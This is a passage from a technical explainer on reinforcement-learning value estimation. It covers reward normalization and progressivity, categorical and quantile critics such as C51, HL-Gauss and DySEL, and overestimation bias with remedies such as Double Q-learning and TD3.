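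The actor needs its own normalization because it learns from returns in their original units. DreamerV3 divides these returns by the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles, but only if that range is greater than 1. This limit keeps it from magnifying noise when the agent has found almost no reward.

BSuite, a collection of small diagnostic tasks, includes five tasks in both a basic version and a version with rescaled rewards. The average scores that Hafner and colleagues report for these tasks are:

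| | Basic version | Rescaled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| PPO | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| DreamerV3 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

DreamerV3 had the highest score with rescaled rewards, and its score dropped much less than DQN's. PPO, which normalized its rewards with running statistics, had no drop. PPO's score was low because it was worse at the tasks to begin with. Running normalization, like symlog, can therefore make an agent robust to reward scale, at least on small tasks.

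Symlog also doesn't balance the different losses inside a world model. *HarmonyDream* (2023) calls symlog a static transformation and reports that DreamerV3's reward loss was still about a hundredth of its image loss on visually complex robot tasks. Its method adjusts the balance during training, which further improved DreamerV3.

*MuDreamer* (2024) builds on DreamerV3 but learns its world model without reconstructing images. Dreamer 4, DreamerV3's direct successor, also focuses on the world model, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap gave a new architecture and training objective in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. The agent learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft entirely from recorded data.

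### Rewards that grow as the agent advances

In some tasks, the rewards get larger as the agent makes progress. An investor with little capital has to do well with small sums before making large profits. In Video Pinball, a bonus multiplier keeps rising until the player loses the ball. Dann and Thangarajah call this reward progressivity. They suspected that the large rewards would dominate training and make the agent worse at the early, low-reward part of the task, so that it could no longer reach the later part.

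They built two games to test this. Ponglantis starts as Pong, where each point is worth 1, and switches to Atlantis once the agent has scored 10 points. Rewards in Atlantis are about 1,000 times larger. Exponential Pong is ordinary Pong with each reward multiplied by 2ⁿ, where n is the player's current score, so the multiplier can reach about a million.

DQN with h and an agent with Pop-Art both failed almost completely at Exponential Pong. In Ponglantis, the Pop-Art agent barely got beyond the Pong phase, while DQN with h made some progress in Atlantis. The Ponglantis results are consistent with how each method scales values. Once Pop-Art has adapted to Atlantis, it divides the errors from Pong by a very large number. The square root in h shrinks small rewards less than large ones, turning a reward of 1,000 into 40.6 and a reward of 1 into 0.42, which reduces the ratio between them from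 1,000 to about 96.

Easier versions of Ponglantis showed roughly where each method fails. DQN with h did much better once the researchers divided the Atlantis rewards by 10, so it could tolerate about a 100-fold jump in reward size. Pop-Art learned reliably only when they divided the rewards by 100. When they put Atlantis before Pong, all the agents improved steadily, which confirms that the order of the rewards was the main problem for Pop-Art. DQN with h still did worse than in the easiest version, so it also had trouble with the size of the rewards.

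A logarithm would compress the jump further. Dann and Thangarajah were wary of this because the contraction guarantee no longer holds, although DreamerV3 has since worked well without it. Their own solution, Spectral DQN, splits each reward into components between −1 and 1. The components correspond to a row of buckets with widths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a reward fills the buckets from the left. A reward of 6.5 fills the first two and 87.5% of the third:

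6.5 = 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 4 × 0.875

The network has separate Q-values for each component. To choose an action, the agent multiplies each component's Q-values by its bucket width and adds the results. No component's return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), however large the rewards are. Unlike h, the method doesn't undervalue gambles, because it splits individual rewards and the total is a plain weighted sum. With tabular Q-values and enough components, it behaves exactly like ordinary Q-learning.

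The components also let researchers choose how much large rewards influence training. Spectral DQN divides each component's loss by the variance of its targets, which gives the components roughly equal influence on the shared layers. It scored much higher than the other agents in Ponglantis and eventually beat the computer player comfortably in Exponential Pong. A version that weighted the losses by bucket width did worse than DQN with h, so splitting the rewards is not enough on its own.

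The results on six standard Atari games were more mixed. Spectral DQN was clearly better than both alternatives in Bowling, Chopper Command and Video Pinball, worse than DQN with h in Centipede, and at least as good as both in the other two. Reward progressivity can't fully explain these results, because DQN with h handled a hundredfold jump in reward size in Ponglantis, and no standard Atari game has a jump that large. Dann and Thangarajah suggest that smaller targets and better learned features also helped. In Centipede, losing a life sets off a stream of small rewards. They suspect that the network had learned to associate small rewards with large ones, and so overestimated the value of dying.

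The designer has to choose the number of components in advance. Dann and Thangarajah used 21, which cover rewards up to about 2.1 million. Rewards that start at 1 and grow by 2% per step would pass this limit after about 735 steps. Each extra component doubles the limit, but it also magnifies the network's errors. The last of the 21 has a weight of 2²⁰, so an error of 0.001 in its output changes the total by about 1,000.

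## Predicting values as probabilities over a fixed range

Most of the critics described so far output a single number, and nothing in the network limits how large it can grow. A categorical critic instead outputs a probability for each value on a fixed list. Its value estimate is the average of the list, weighted by those probabilities, so it always lies between the lowest and highest values on the list. This range is called the critic's support, and the designer normally has to choose it before training starts.

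### How C51 works

*A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) introduced C51, a version of DQN with a categorical critic. In distributional RL methods such as C51, the critic predicts the probability distribution of the return, not just its average. C51 is named for its 51 possible return values, called atoms, which run from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.4. For each action, the network outputs one number per atom, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities.

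To learn from a step with reward r and next state s′, the algorithm does the following:

1. It calculates the average return of each action in s′ and picks the action with the highest average.
2. It takes that action's probabilities and moves each atom z to r + γz. Discounting shrinks the distribution towards zero, and the reward then shifts it.
3. It projects the result back onto the original atoms. Each moved atom usually lands between two of them, so the algorithm splits its probability between the two, giving more to the closer one. Anything beyond −10 or 10 goes to the atom at that end.
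4. It adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy −Σ pᵢ log p̂ᵢ, where pᵢ is the target probability of atom i and p̂ᵢ is the predicted one.

Suppose the next state has a 70% chance of a return of 4 and a 30% chance of 0, the reward is 1 and γ is 0.99. The atom at 4 moves to 4.96, which lies between the atoms at 4.8 and 5.2. It is closer to 4.8, so 4.8 gets 60% of its probability and 5.2 gets 40%. The atom at 0 moves to 1, halfway between 0.8 and 1.2, so each of those gets half of its probability. The average of the projected distribution is 3.772, which equals the ordinary target, 1 + 0.99 × 2.8.

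Cross-entropy also prevents oversized gradients. Its gradient for each of the 51 outputs is the predicted probability minus the target probability, so its magnitude never exceeds 1, even if the reward is a million.

On 57 Atari games, C51 reached a mean score of 701% of human performance and a median of 178%, compared with 228% and 79% for DQN. The paper originally gave C51's mean as 1,010%. The error came entirely from Atlantis, the game that trained agents never lose, where some evaluation episodes had run past the usual 30-minute limit.

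The convergence theory is more complicated than for ordinary values. For a fixed policy, Bellemare and colleagues prove that the distributional update is a contraction. When the agent keeps switching to the best action, the averages still converge, but the distributions may not. For example, if one action always gives a reward of 0 and another gives 1 or −1 with equal probability, both are worth 0 on average. Depending on how the agent breaks the tie, its prediction for the previous state can alternate between the two distributions forever. This does no harm to an agent that only uses the averages. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) later gave a convergence proof for categorical algorithms that learn from samples.

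### Returns beyond the last atom

C51 learned from clipped rewards with γ = 0.99, so the true value of a state could be as high as 100, ten times the highest atom. An average reward above 0.1 per step takes the true value past 10. Bellemare and colleagues chose the range after preliminary experiments on five games.

Suppose one action leads to a return of 12 and another to a return of 37. The projection puts both on the atom at 10, so the agent cannot tell them apart, however much data it collects. It can even prefer the worse action. An action with an even chance of returning 37 or 0 has an expected return of 18.5, but C51 would value it at 5 and instead choose an action with a guaranteed return of 12, which it values at 10.

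The same cap produces a finite estimate even when the true value is infinite. In the St. Petersburg gamble, C51 would represent the payoffs of 2, 4 and 8 correctly and treat every larger one as 10, giving an estimated value of 4.25.

Bellemare and colleagues describe the fixed range as a way of treating all extreme returns as equivalent. They were surprised to find that DQN performed significantly worse in most games with a similar limit on its values, so C51's success probably doesn't come from the limit.

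Quantile methods avoid the limit by fixing the probabilities and learning the values. In QR-DQN, for example, one output might estimate the return that the agent will fall short of 10% of the time, and another the return that it will fall short of 90% of the time. IQN takes the percentage as an input, so a single network can estimate any quantile. Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Bridge Critics*, give the usual loss for a quantile τ:

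|τ − 1{u < 0}| × Huber(u)

Here u is the target minus the prediction, and 1{u < 0} is 1 if the prediction is too high and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.9, the loss is nine times as large for a prediction that is too low as for one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes the output up to the 90th percentile of the targets.

A quantile critic outputs ordinary numbers, so it can represent returns of 12 and 37 without any change to its settings. *A Unified Framework for Factorizing Distributional Value Functions for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives this as the reason later work moved to quantiles, since C51 often needs a new range when the size of the rewards changes. With exact quantiles at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, the estimated value of the St. Petersburg gamble would be 6.2, and adding more quantiles would raise it.

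Quantile critics need a lot of data to estimate extreme quantiles well, and their outputs can cross, so that the 80% quantile is above the 90% one. Their outputs also have no fixed range, so bootstrapping can push them up without limit, as it can for an ordinary critic.

### Classification without a return distribution

C51 learns the distribution of returns and also replaces DQN's squared error with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) separated these two changes. Its critic also outputs probabilities, but it learns from the ordinary target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), a single number. The algorithm converts that number into probabilities over the atoms, so their spread no longer describes how random the return is.

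Putting all the probability on the nearest atom doesn't work well. Suppose the atoms are 0.4 apart, the next state is worth 4, and the reward is 0. The discounted target is 3.96, which rounds back up to 4. The same happens at every earlier state, so the discount has no effect.

A two-hot target avoids rounding by dividing the probability between the two nearest atoms so that their average equals the target exactly. DreamerV3's critic uses targets of this kind with exponentially spaced atoms. HL-Gauss draws a bell curve around the target and gives each atom the area of the curve that falls in its bin. The usual standard deviation is 0.75 bin widths, which spreads the probability over about six bins. For a target of 4.96, the two methods give:

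| Atom | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hot | 0% | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| HL-Gauss | 0.6% | 10.9% | 43.8% | 37.6% | 6.9% | 0.3% |

HL-Gauss also gives an average of almost exactly 4.96. Its advantage is that neighboring atoms share the training signal, so the network learns that 4.8 is closer to 5.2 than to −3.

On 60 Atari games, Farebrother and colleagues found that DQN with HL-Gauss did better than both C51 and DQN with squared error, whereas the two-hot version did worse than the squared-error version. An agent can therefore get the benefits of C51 without learning the return distribution, but cross-entropy alone isn't enough. This fits with *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (2019), which concluded that a better-behaved loss could not fully explain C51's performance.

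The gains were larger with big networks. When one agent learned 63 variants of Asteroids, its performance with squared error fell sharply as the network grew to 44 million parameters, while its performance with HL-Gauss improved slightly. An agent that used HL-Gauss to learn 40 games from recorded data scored about 45% more than the best earlier result. On simulated robot tasks of grasping and lifting kitchen objects, peak performance was 67% higher with HL-Gauss than with squared error.

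HL-Gauss also helped a Transformer learn to play chess from the move evaluations of Stockfish, a leading chess program. Without any search, the Transformer nearly matched a version of AlphaZero that ran 400 search simulations. The targets come from Stockfish, so the task has no bootstrapping, and part of the method's advantage is therefore unrelated to unstable value estimates. HL-Gauss was compared with targets that put all the probability on one bin, because earlier work had already found squared error to be worse.

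### Why the loss matters

Farebrother and colleagues tested whether the bounded output caused the gains. They kept the softmax and the fixed list of atoms but trained the average with squared error. This critic's estimates also could not leave the range, but it did no better than an ordinary critic, whether it learned from its own play or from recorded data.

Noise explains part of HL-Gauss's advantage over squared error. When the researchers added random noise to recorded rewards, performance fell more slowly with HL-Gauss. Their standard Atari setup also repeats the agent's previous action 25% of the time, and without this randomness the two methods performed about equally well.

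*Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to prefer cross-entropy. If an agent picks the action with the highest predicted value, it falls short of the best policy by at most the sum of two average absolute prediction errors, one for the actions it picks and one for the best actions. Squared error gives large, rare mistakes much more weight than this bound does.

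They demonstrate the problem with a choice between two predictors. Suppose there are 10,000 observations. All but one come from a common situation whose true value is almost 1, and the other comes from a rare situation where the outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The correct predictor gives 0.5 for the rare situation. The wrong one gives 0 for the rare situation and a value that is 1/300 too low for the common one.

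If the rare outcome is 0, the correct predictor has a squared error of 0.25 on it. The wrong predictor's 9,999 small errors add up to only 0.11, so minimizing squared error selects the wrong predictor. With log-loss, the two-outcome version of cross-entropy, the correct predictor's loss is 0.69 higher on the rare observation, but the wrong predictor's total loss is 31 higher in the common situation. Log-loss therefore selects the correct predictor, because it penalizes small errors much more heavily than squared error does when the true value is close to the maximum.

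When the best policy earns nearly the maximum possible reward, the error bound for log-loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n observations. On some problems, training with squared error can leave an average absolute error of at least 1/(3√n), with a probability of at least 18%. With 100 times as much data, the log-loss bound shrinks by a factor of 100, while the squared-error bound shrinks by only a factor of 10. The proofs assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, so they don't apply to unbounded rewards. They also cover only single decisions, although Ayoub and colleagues argue that the ideas extend to full RL.

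The experiment used a simple critic with fixed features to balance a pendulum, a task where the best policy earns the maximum return. With a smaller feature set, log-loss and a categorical loss led to fewer failures than squared error. With a larger set, all three performed similarly, although log-loss learned fastest. The categorical loss was sensitive to the number and spacing of its bins. The experiment covers only one environment, but it is useful evidence because nearly all the experimental support for distributional methods had come from deep networks, as *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) noted.

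### Learning the ends of the range

A range that is too narrow cuts off large returns. HL-Gauss also distorts targets near the ends of the range, because part of the bell curve falls outside. If the range ends at 10 and the standard deviation is 0.3, a target of exactly 10 loses half its curve, and the average of the rest is about 9.76. This error is called truncation bias, and bootstrapping passes it on to earlier states.

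A range that is too wide makes the bins coarse. With 128 bins from −100 to 100, each bin is 1.56 wide, and raising a two-hot target by 0.1 moves only about 6% of the probability from one atom to the next. With the same number of bins from −10 to 10, the same change moves 64%. A wide range therefore gives the critic a much weaker signal about small differences between actions. No fixed range is ideal throughout training, since a good policy may earn returns many times larger than those of the random policy it started from.

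Chang, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method called DySEL that learns the range during training. It starts from an upper limit on the critic's squared error, which can be written as

squared error ≤ 4M² × D + 2 × (truncation bias)²

where M is the larger of the two ends of the range in absolute size, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the target ones. For the same D, a range of −100 to 100 makes the first term 100 times as large as a range of −10 to 10. This is only an upper limit, so the actual error need not be 100 times as large, but it suggests using the narrowest range that avoids truncation.

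A small second network outputs the two ends of the range, and both networks train to minimize

αM + (1/α) × cross-entropy

on the condition that no more than 0.5% of the bell curve lies outside the range. A penalty enforces this condition. Its weight rises while too much of the curve is outside, which pushes the ends outwards. The setting α controls how strongly the method favors a small range.

Both the term αM and the condition are necessary. Removing αM made the range grow towards infinity. A wide enough range puts every target in the same bin, which the critic can then predict perfectly without learning anything about the values. Removing the condition instead made the range too narrow on tasks such as Cheetah Run, where it needed to expand. The method also needed a minimum standard deviation of 0.3, because otherwise it could satisfy the condition by narrowing the bell curve.

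Tests of DySEL used TD3, an actor-critic method for continuous control, on 11 simulated robot tasks with ten random seeds per task. They compared DySEL with HL-Gauss on a fixed range of −100 to 100. DySEL matched HL-Gauss on most tasks and did clearly better on some, particularly those with a humanoid robot. On two tasks, neither method improved meaningfully on squared error.

Rewards in these tasks lie between 0 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so the fixed range already covered every possible true value. Any benefit therefore came from finer bins, and the experiment didn't test whether DySEL can handle returns of unknown size. The results are somewhat optimistic because Chang and colleagues chose α separately for each task using the same seeds they reported. DySEL users choose α instead of two range limits, which is simpler but still requires tuning.

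Using the final range that DySEL had learned as a fixed range from the start improved ordinary HL-Gauss on two tasks, including Humanoid Run. It worked less well on Fish Swim and Humanoid Stand, where DySEL's range had gradually widened, so adapting the range during training seems to help on those tasks.

The learned ranges were almost symmetric around zero, even though no true value in these tasks is negative. This wastes about half the bins. The penalty depends only on the end farther from zero, so once the upper end is at 50, moving the lower end to −50 does not increase the penalty. Chang and colleagues suggest penalizing the two ends separately.

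### Bins at powers of two

Evenly spaced bins are a poor choice when values span several orders of magnitude. Strang, Alès and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *A Markov Decision Process for Variable Selection in Branch & Bound*, where they trained an agent to speed up branch and bound, a standard method for optimization problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. The method builds a tree by repeatedly splitting a problem into two smaller ones, and the agent chooses which variable to split on. Each split adds two nodes and has a reward of −2, so with γ = 1, the value of a node is minus the number of nodes that the method will add below it.

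In the training problems, these values ranged from −2 to about −1,000,000. If 51 equal bins covered this range, each would be nearly 20,000 wide, and trees of 10 and 10,000 nodes would fall into the same bin. Strang and colleagues therefore centered the bins at −2, −4, −8 and so on, so 20 bins reach past −1,000,000. They applied HL-Gauss to the logarithm of the tree size, then converted the probabilities back to a value by averaging the powers of two.

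Smoothing on one scale and averaging on another introduces a bias, because large values weigh more in the average. With the usual standard deviation of 0.75 bin widths, a target of 1,024 nodes becomes a probability distribution whose average is about 1,196. If every action's value is too large by the same proportion, the agent still picks the right action, but bootstrapping can compound the error. A two-hot target calculated on the original scale would avoid the bias.

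The agent still worked well. It needed an average of 152 nodes on a standard set of test problems, and 172 when the researchers replaced HL-Gauss with squared error. This comparison changed both the loss and the scale, so it doesn't show how much the logarithmic bins contributed.

The agent struggled more on problems larger than those it had trained on, and fell well behind a network trained to imitate a strong but slow branching rule. Strang and colleagues think this was mainly because the critic had to evaluate subtrees far larger than any it had encountered. Even if the range includes large values, the critic still has to learn when to predict them.

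### Whether a fixed range prevents divergence

A fixed range stops the estimate from growing without limit, but the cause of the growth can remain. Suppose the faulty critic from the first section, whose estimate kept growing although the true value was 100, had a range of −200 to 200. Its estimate would reach 200 after about 110 updates and stay there. The next target would be about 203, but the projection would move it back to 200. The prediction would then match the target and the loss would be close to zero, although the estimate was twice the true value. If the estimates for all actions reached 200, the agent would have no basis for choosing between them.

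This is still better than unlimited growth. The numbers stay finite, the gradients stay small, and the critic can recover if the fault disappears. Exact updates would then bring an estimate of 200 to within 1 of the true value in about 460 sweeps, compared with about 1,375 sweeps for an estimate of one million.

The experiments give little reason to think the range does more than this. In Farebrother and colleagues' tests on recorded Atari games, agents trained with squared error got worse during long training runs, while those trained with HL-Gauss or C51 generally remained stable. Since the bounded output alone brought no substantial gain, the stability seems to have come mainly from the loss. But cross-entropy doesn't keep values bounded by itself either, since DySEL's range grew out of control without αM, although this happened because the loss favored wide bins, not because of feedback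 from bootstrapping.

A more direct test would use tasks where an ordinary critic diverges and record how much probability a categorical critic puts on its last atoms. If the range ends below r_max/(1 − γ), the critic may put all its probability on the last atom simply because the true value lies above the range. If the range extends well beyond that ceiling, as in the example with 200, probability that collects at the end must be an error. However, a wider range with the same number of atoms has coarser bins.

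## Overestimation from taking the maximum

Restricting a critic's estimates to a fixed range does not correct errors within that range. One such error comes from the Q-learning target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′). When the estimates for the next state are noisy, the highest one is often high partly because its error is positive. The target is then too high on average, even if each estimate is right on average. Researchers call this overestimation bias or maximization bias.

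### How large the bias is

Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently either 1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher of the two estimates is 1 unless both are −1, which happens a quarter of the time. The higher estimate therefore averages 0.5, although the true maximum is 0.

The general proof is short. The maximum is never lower than the estimate for the action that is truly best, and that estimate is right on average. So

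E[max estimated value] ≥ max true value

The size of the bias depends on the noise, the number of actions and how close their true values are. The Atari controller has 18 actions. If all 18 are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the maximum is too high by about 1.82 on average. With two equally good actions, it is too high by 0.56. If one of the two is better by 3, the bias falls below 0.01, because the noise rarely changes which estimate is highest.

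Taking the maximum can overestimate values even when the errors aren't random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves that if m actions are equally good and the errors in their estimated values sum to zero with a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). This bound is 0.24 for 18 actions and C = 1. The paper also fits a separate polynomial to noise-free samples of the value of each of ten equally good actions. The highest of the ten curves lay above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible polynomials that passed through every sample overestimated more, because they were less accurate between samples.

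Bootstrapping then passes the bias from state to state. Let b be the error that all the estimates share, and suppose that fresh noise of the same size enters at every backup (each time the agent computes a target from the next state's estimates). With 18 equal actions, each backup changes the shared error to

b ← γ(b + 1.82)

which settles at 1.82γ/(1 − γ). This is about 16 at γ = 0.9, 180 at γ = 0.99 and 1,800 at γ = 0.999. For rewards between −1 and 1, an error of 180 is enough to push the estimates past the ceiling of 100, even if every true value is 0. But the error is finite, and it shrinks in proportion to the noise. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it would be 18.

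The limit exists only because the noise stays the same size. If the noise were always 1% of the estimate, each backup would multiply the estimate by 0.99 × 1.0182, or about 1.008, so the estimate would grow without limit. Maximization bias alone can produce very large estimates, but unlimited growth also requires errors that grow with the estimates.

### When overestimation changes the policy

Overestimation does harm when it is uneven enough to change the ranking of actions. If every estimate is 50 too high, the agent still picks the right action.

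Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010) tests Q-learning on a simulated game of roulette, in which the agent could place any of 170 bets of $1 or walk away with nothing. Almost all the bets lose 5.3 cents on average, so the agent should walk away. After 100,000 trials of every action, Q-learning valued each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. These values were within 4 cents of each other, so the error hardly affected the choice between bets. But walking away ends the game, so its target contains no estimate of a next state and its value stays at $0, which means an agent that always chose the highest-valued action would never stop betting.

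The error was also persistent. With the experiment's learning rate of 1/n on the n-th trial and γ of 0.95, an error shared by all the bets shrinks roughly as n^(−0.05), so halving it takes about a million times as many trials. A learning rate of 1/n^0.8 worked better, but Q-learning still valued the bets at about $9.60 after 100,000 trials.

Overestimation from taking the maximum differs from the deliberate optimism that some agents use for exploration. Setting the initial values too high encourages an agent to try every action, and the optimism fades as the agent gathers data. In roulette, taking the maximum led Q-learning to overvalue bets even after it had tried them 100,000 times.

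The Double DQN paper measured the bias in Atari agents by comparing DQN's predictions with the discounted returns the trained agents collected. DQN overestimated in all 49 games tested, even though the games were deterministic and added no noise of their own. In Pong the overestimation was slight and the agent still played optimally. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor the estimates became extremely large, and the agent's scores fell as the estimates rose. Double DQN, which differed only in how it calculated the target, was much more stable in both games, which suggests that overestimation caused the drop in scores.

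### Choosing with one estimate, evaluating with another

Double Q-learning keeps two tables of values, A and B, and randomly picks one to update after each step. When it updates A, it uses A to choose the best next action and B to evaluate that action:

target = r + γ Q_B(s′, a\*), where a\* is the action with the highest value in A

The error that made A choose a\* is then largely unrelated to B's error for the same action.

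Choosing the action with table A and taking its value from table B removes the upward bias but can introduce a downward one. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and each estimate is independently too high or too low by 1 with equal probability. The larger of the two estimates in a single table averages 1.25. Table A picks the worse action a quarter of the time, so table B's value for the chosen action averages 0.75. Van Hasselt proves that this value is too low on average whenever noise can make table A choose an inferior action. It is unbiased if all the actions are equally good.

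In roulette, Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster than Q-learning and did not underestimate them significantly. Van Hasselt also tested it on a small grid where each step before the goal gave a reward of −12 or +10 at random. Double Q-learning earned much more reward than Q-learning there, but after 10,000 steps its estimate for the starting square was not much closer to the correct value. The policy must have been better because the method ranked the actions better, not because its errors were smaller overall.

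Double DQN applies the idea without training a second network. The current network chooses the next action, and the target network, which DQN already has, evaluates it. This raised the median score on the 49 Atari games from 93.5% to 114.7% of human performance, even with the settings tuned for DQN. Road Runner improved from 233% to 617%. However, the score fell in 18 games, including Centipede, where it dropped from 63% to 21%.

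The target network is an old copy of the current one, so the two have many errors in common. Immediately after each copy they are identical, and Double DQN is the same as DQN. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. They trained two Q-functions, each of which evaluated the actions chosen by the other, and varied how much of the network the two had in common:

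| Shared layers | Score relative to Double DQN | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden layers | 31% higher | Mostly upward |
| Convolutional layers only | 32% higher | Often downward |
| None | 23% higher | Often downward, with the lowest estimates overall |

The scores are averages over the middle half of the results. The version with all hidden layers shared overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games and outperformed it in 47.

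Separating the two Q-functions further reduced overestimation, but the agents did not play better. On a subset of 11 games, giving each Q-function its own replay buffer lowered the estimates again, but it also reduced scores, slightly for the version with shared layers and severely for the one with separate networks. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that shared layers help each Q-function generalize beyond its own data.

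Their agents also made half as many gradient updates as Double DQN, which could have slowed the build-up of errors. When the researchers doubled the number of updates on the same 11 games, the scores fell, but the agents still overestimated less than Double DQN, so fewer updates can't be the whole explanation.

### Taking the lower of two estimates

In actor-critic methods for continuous control, the actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. It can therefore favour actions whose values the critic overestimates, much as taking a maximum does, even though these methods don't calculate one. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) tested this with DDPG, an earlier actor-critic algorithm, on two simulated walking robots. It compared the critic's average prediction over 10,000 states with the average return from 1,000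 episodes, and found clear overestimation for both robots.

Double DQN's remedy made little difference here, because the actor changes slowly and the current and target networks remain too similar. Training two actors and two critics, as in the original Double Q-learning, helped more but did not eliminate the bias. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore proposed TD3, which trains two critics towards the lower of their two estimates:

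target = r + γ min( Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′) )

Here a′ is the actor's choice plus a little random noise, which makes it harder for the actor to exploit a narrow peak in the critic's estimates. TD3 also updates the actor once for every two critic updates.

In the earlier example with actions worth 1 and 0, suppose the first critic chooses the action and the target uses the lower of the two critics' estimates for it. Taking the minimum deliberately biases the target low, so it averages 0.5, compared with 0.75 for Double Q-learning and a true maximum of 1.

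Fujimoto and colleagues removed the minimum from TD3, and also replaced it with the two older remedies. These are the average returns near the end of training, over ten runs:

| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without the minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Double Q-learning instead | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| Double DQN instead | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |

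The minimum was very valuable on three of the robots, especially Ant, but HalfCheetah did slightly better without it.

An experiment on Hopper suggests that the actor makes the critic's errors worse. Without slowly updated target networks, the value estimates converged when the policy was fixed but diverged when the actor kept learning from the critic. A poor critic leads to a poor policy, which can take the agent to states where the critic is even less accurate, so the error added at each update can grow.

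Later methods adjust how pessimistic the target is. REDQ, from 2021, trains a larger group of critics and takes the minimum over a few chosen at random. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes REDQ as a way to stabilize training at high update-to-data ratios. Taking the minimum over a few critics instead of all of them limits the downward bias. If ten critics have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the lowest of all ten estimates is about 1.54 too low on average, while the lower of two chosen at random is about 0.56 too low.

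TQC, from 2020, trains several quantile critics, pools their predicted returns and drops the highest ones before calculating the target. Chen and colleagues call this a softer alternative to the minimum. The designer gets finer control by choosing how many quantiles to drop, but some of the dropped returns may be real. Suppose an action gives a reward of 100 one time in twenty and nothing otherwise. Its true value is 5, but if the algorithm drops the top tenth of a perfectly accurate distribution, the estimate is 0. This makes methods like TQC risky in tasks where most of the value comes from rare, large rewards.

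### The cost of estimates that are too low

Pessimistic errors also accumulate through bootstrapping. If the actor is not exploiting either critic's errors, taking the minimum of the two critics biases the targets downward, with no upward bias to offset it. With independent errors of standard deviation 1, each target is initially 0.56 too low, and at γ = 0.99 the error shared by both critics settles at about −56.

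Fujimoto and colleagues accept that taking the minimum of two critics' estimates can cause underestimation, but they consider this far preferable to overestimation. The actor avoids actions with low estimates, so underestimates are less likely to spread through later targets.

However, pessimism could make an agent explore too little, because avoiding an action also means collecting no new data about it. An agent that overvalues an action will try it and may discover the mistake, whereas a good action with a low estimate may go untried for a long time. Van Hasselt notes that exploration in the grid experiment favored the overvalued actions and so helped Q-learning to correct them.

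Results on HalfCheetah provide some indirect evidence. When Fujimoto and colleagues changed their retuned version of DDPG only by taking the minimum of two critics' estimates, the average return on HalfCheetah fell from 8,401 to 6,470, while the return on Ant rose from 564 to 3,819. Too little exploration could explain the loss on HalfCheetah, but so could inaccurate value estimates, and the experiment didn't distinguish between them.

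Two ways of softening the minimum follow from a simple identity:

min(Q₁, Q₂) = average of Q₁ and Q₂ − half the gap between them

The first is to subtract less of the gap between the two critics' estimates. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) describes a variant of TD3 called WD3, whose target is a weighted mix of the minimum and the average of the two estimates. With equal weights, WD3 subtracts a quarter of the gap from the average, while TD3 subtracts half.

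The second approach is to reduce disagreement between the critics. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, train simulated robots while a second agent disturbs them. They argue that these disturbances make the critics disagree more, and that taking the minimum of their estimates then causes persistent underestimation. Their method penalizes disagreement, scaling the penalty by the typical size of the Q-values, and still uses the minimum in the target. It also discourages the adversary from attacking a robot that is already about to fall. The combined method outperformed earlier adversarial ones. Disagreement is probably a smaller problem in ordinary training, and a strong penalty could make the critics so similar that the minimum no longer protects against overestimation.

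### A loop that starts with a reward

A second critic is useful only if its errors differ from the first's. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported a form of overestimation they call the self-reinforcing trap. It could affect both critics in the same way because it comes from how the network generalizes, not from independent noise.

The loop relies on the effect that the temporal consistency loss was designed to reduce, in which raising the estimate for one screen also raises it for a similar next screen. Chen and colleagues point out that this happens mainly for the same action, because a DQN has a separate output for each action. Suppose the agent moves left and eats a pellet:

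1. The reward raises the value of moving left on the first screen.
2. The next screen looks almost the same, so the value of moving left rises there too, while the other actions' values change less.
3. The maximum for the next screen now selects moving left, which raises the target for the first screen.

Training on this step again repeats the process. If moving left always has the same estimated value on both screens, the update becomes

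Q ← r + γQ

and the estimate approaches r/(1 − γ). For a reward of 1 at γ = 0.99, the limit is 100. If there are no more pellets, the true value is only 1, yet the estimate never exceeds the ceiling of r_max/(1 − γ). The test for soft divergence would therefore miss an error of almost a hundredfold.

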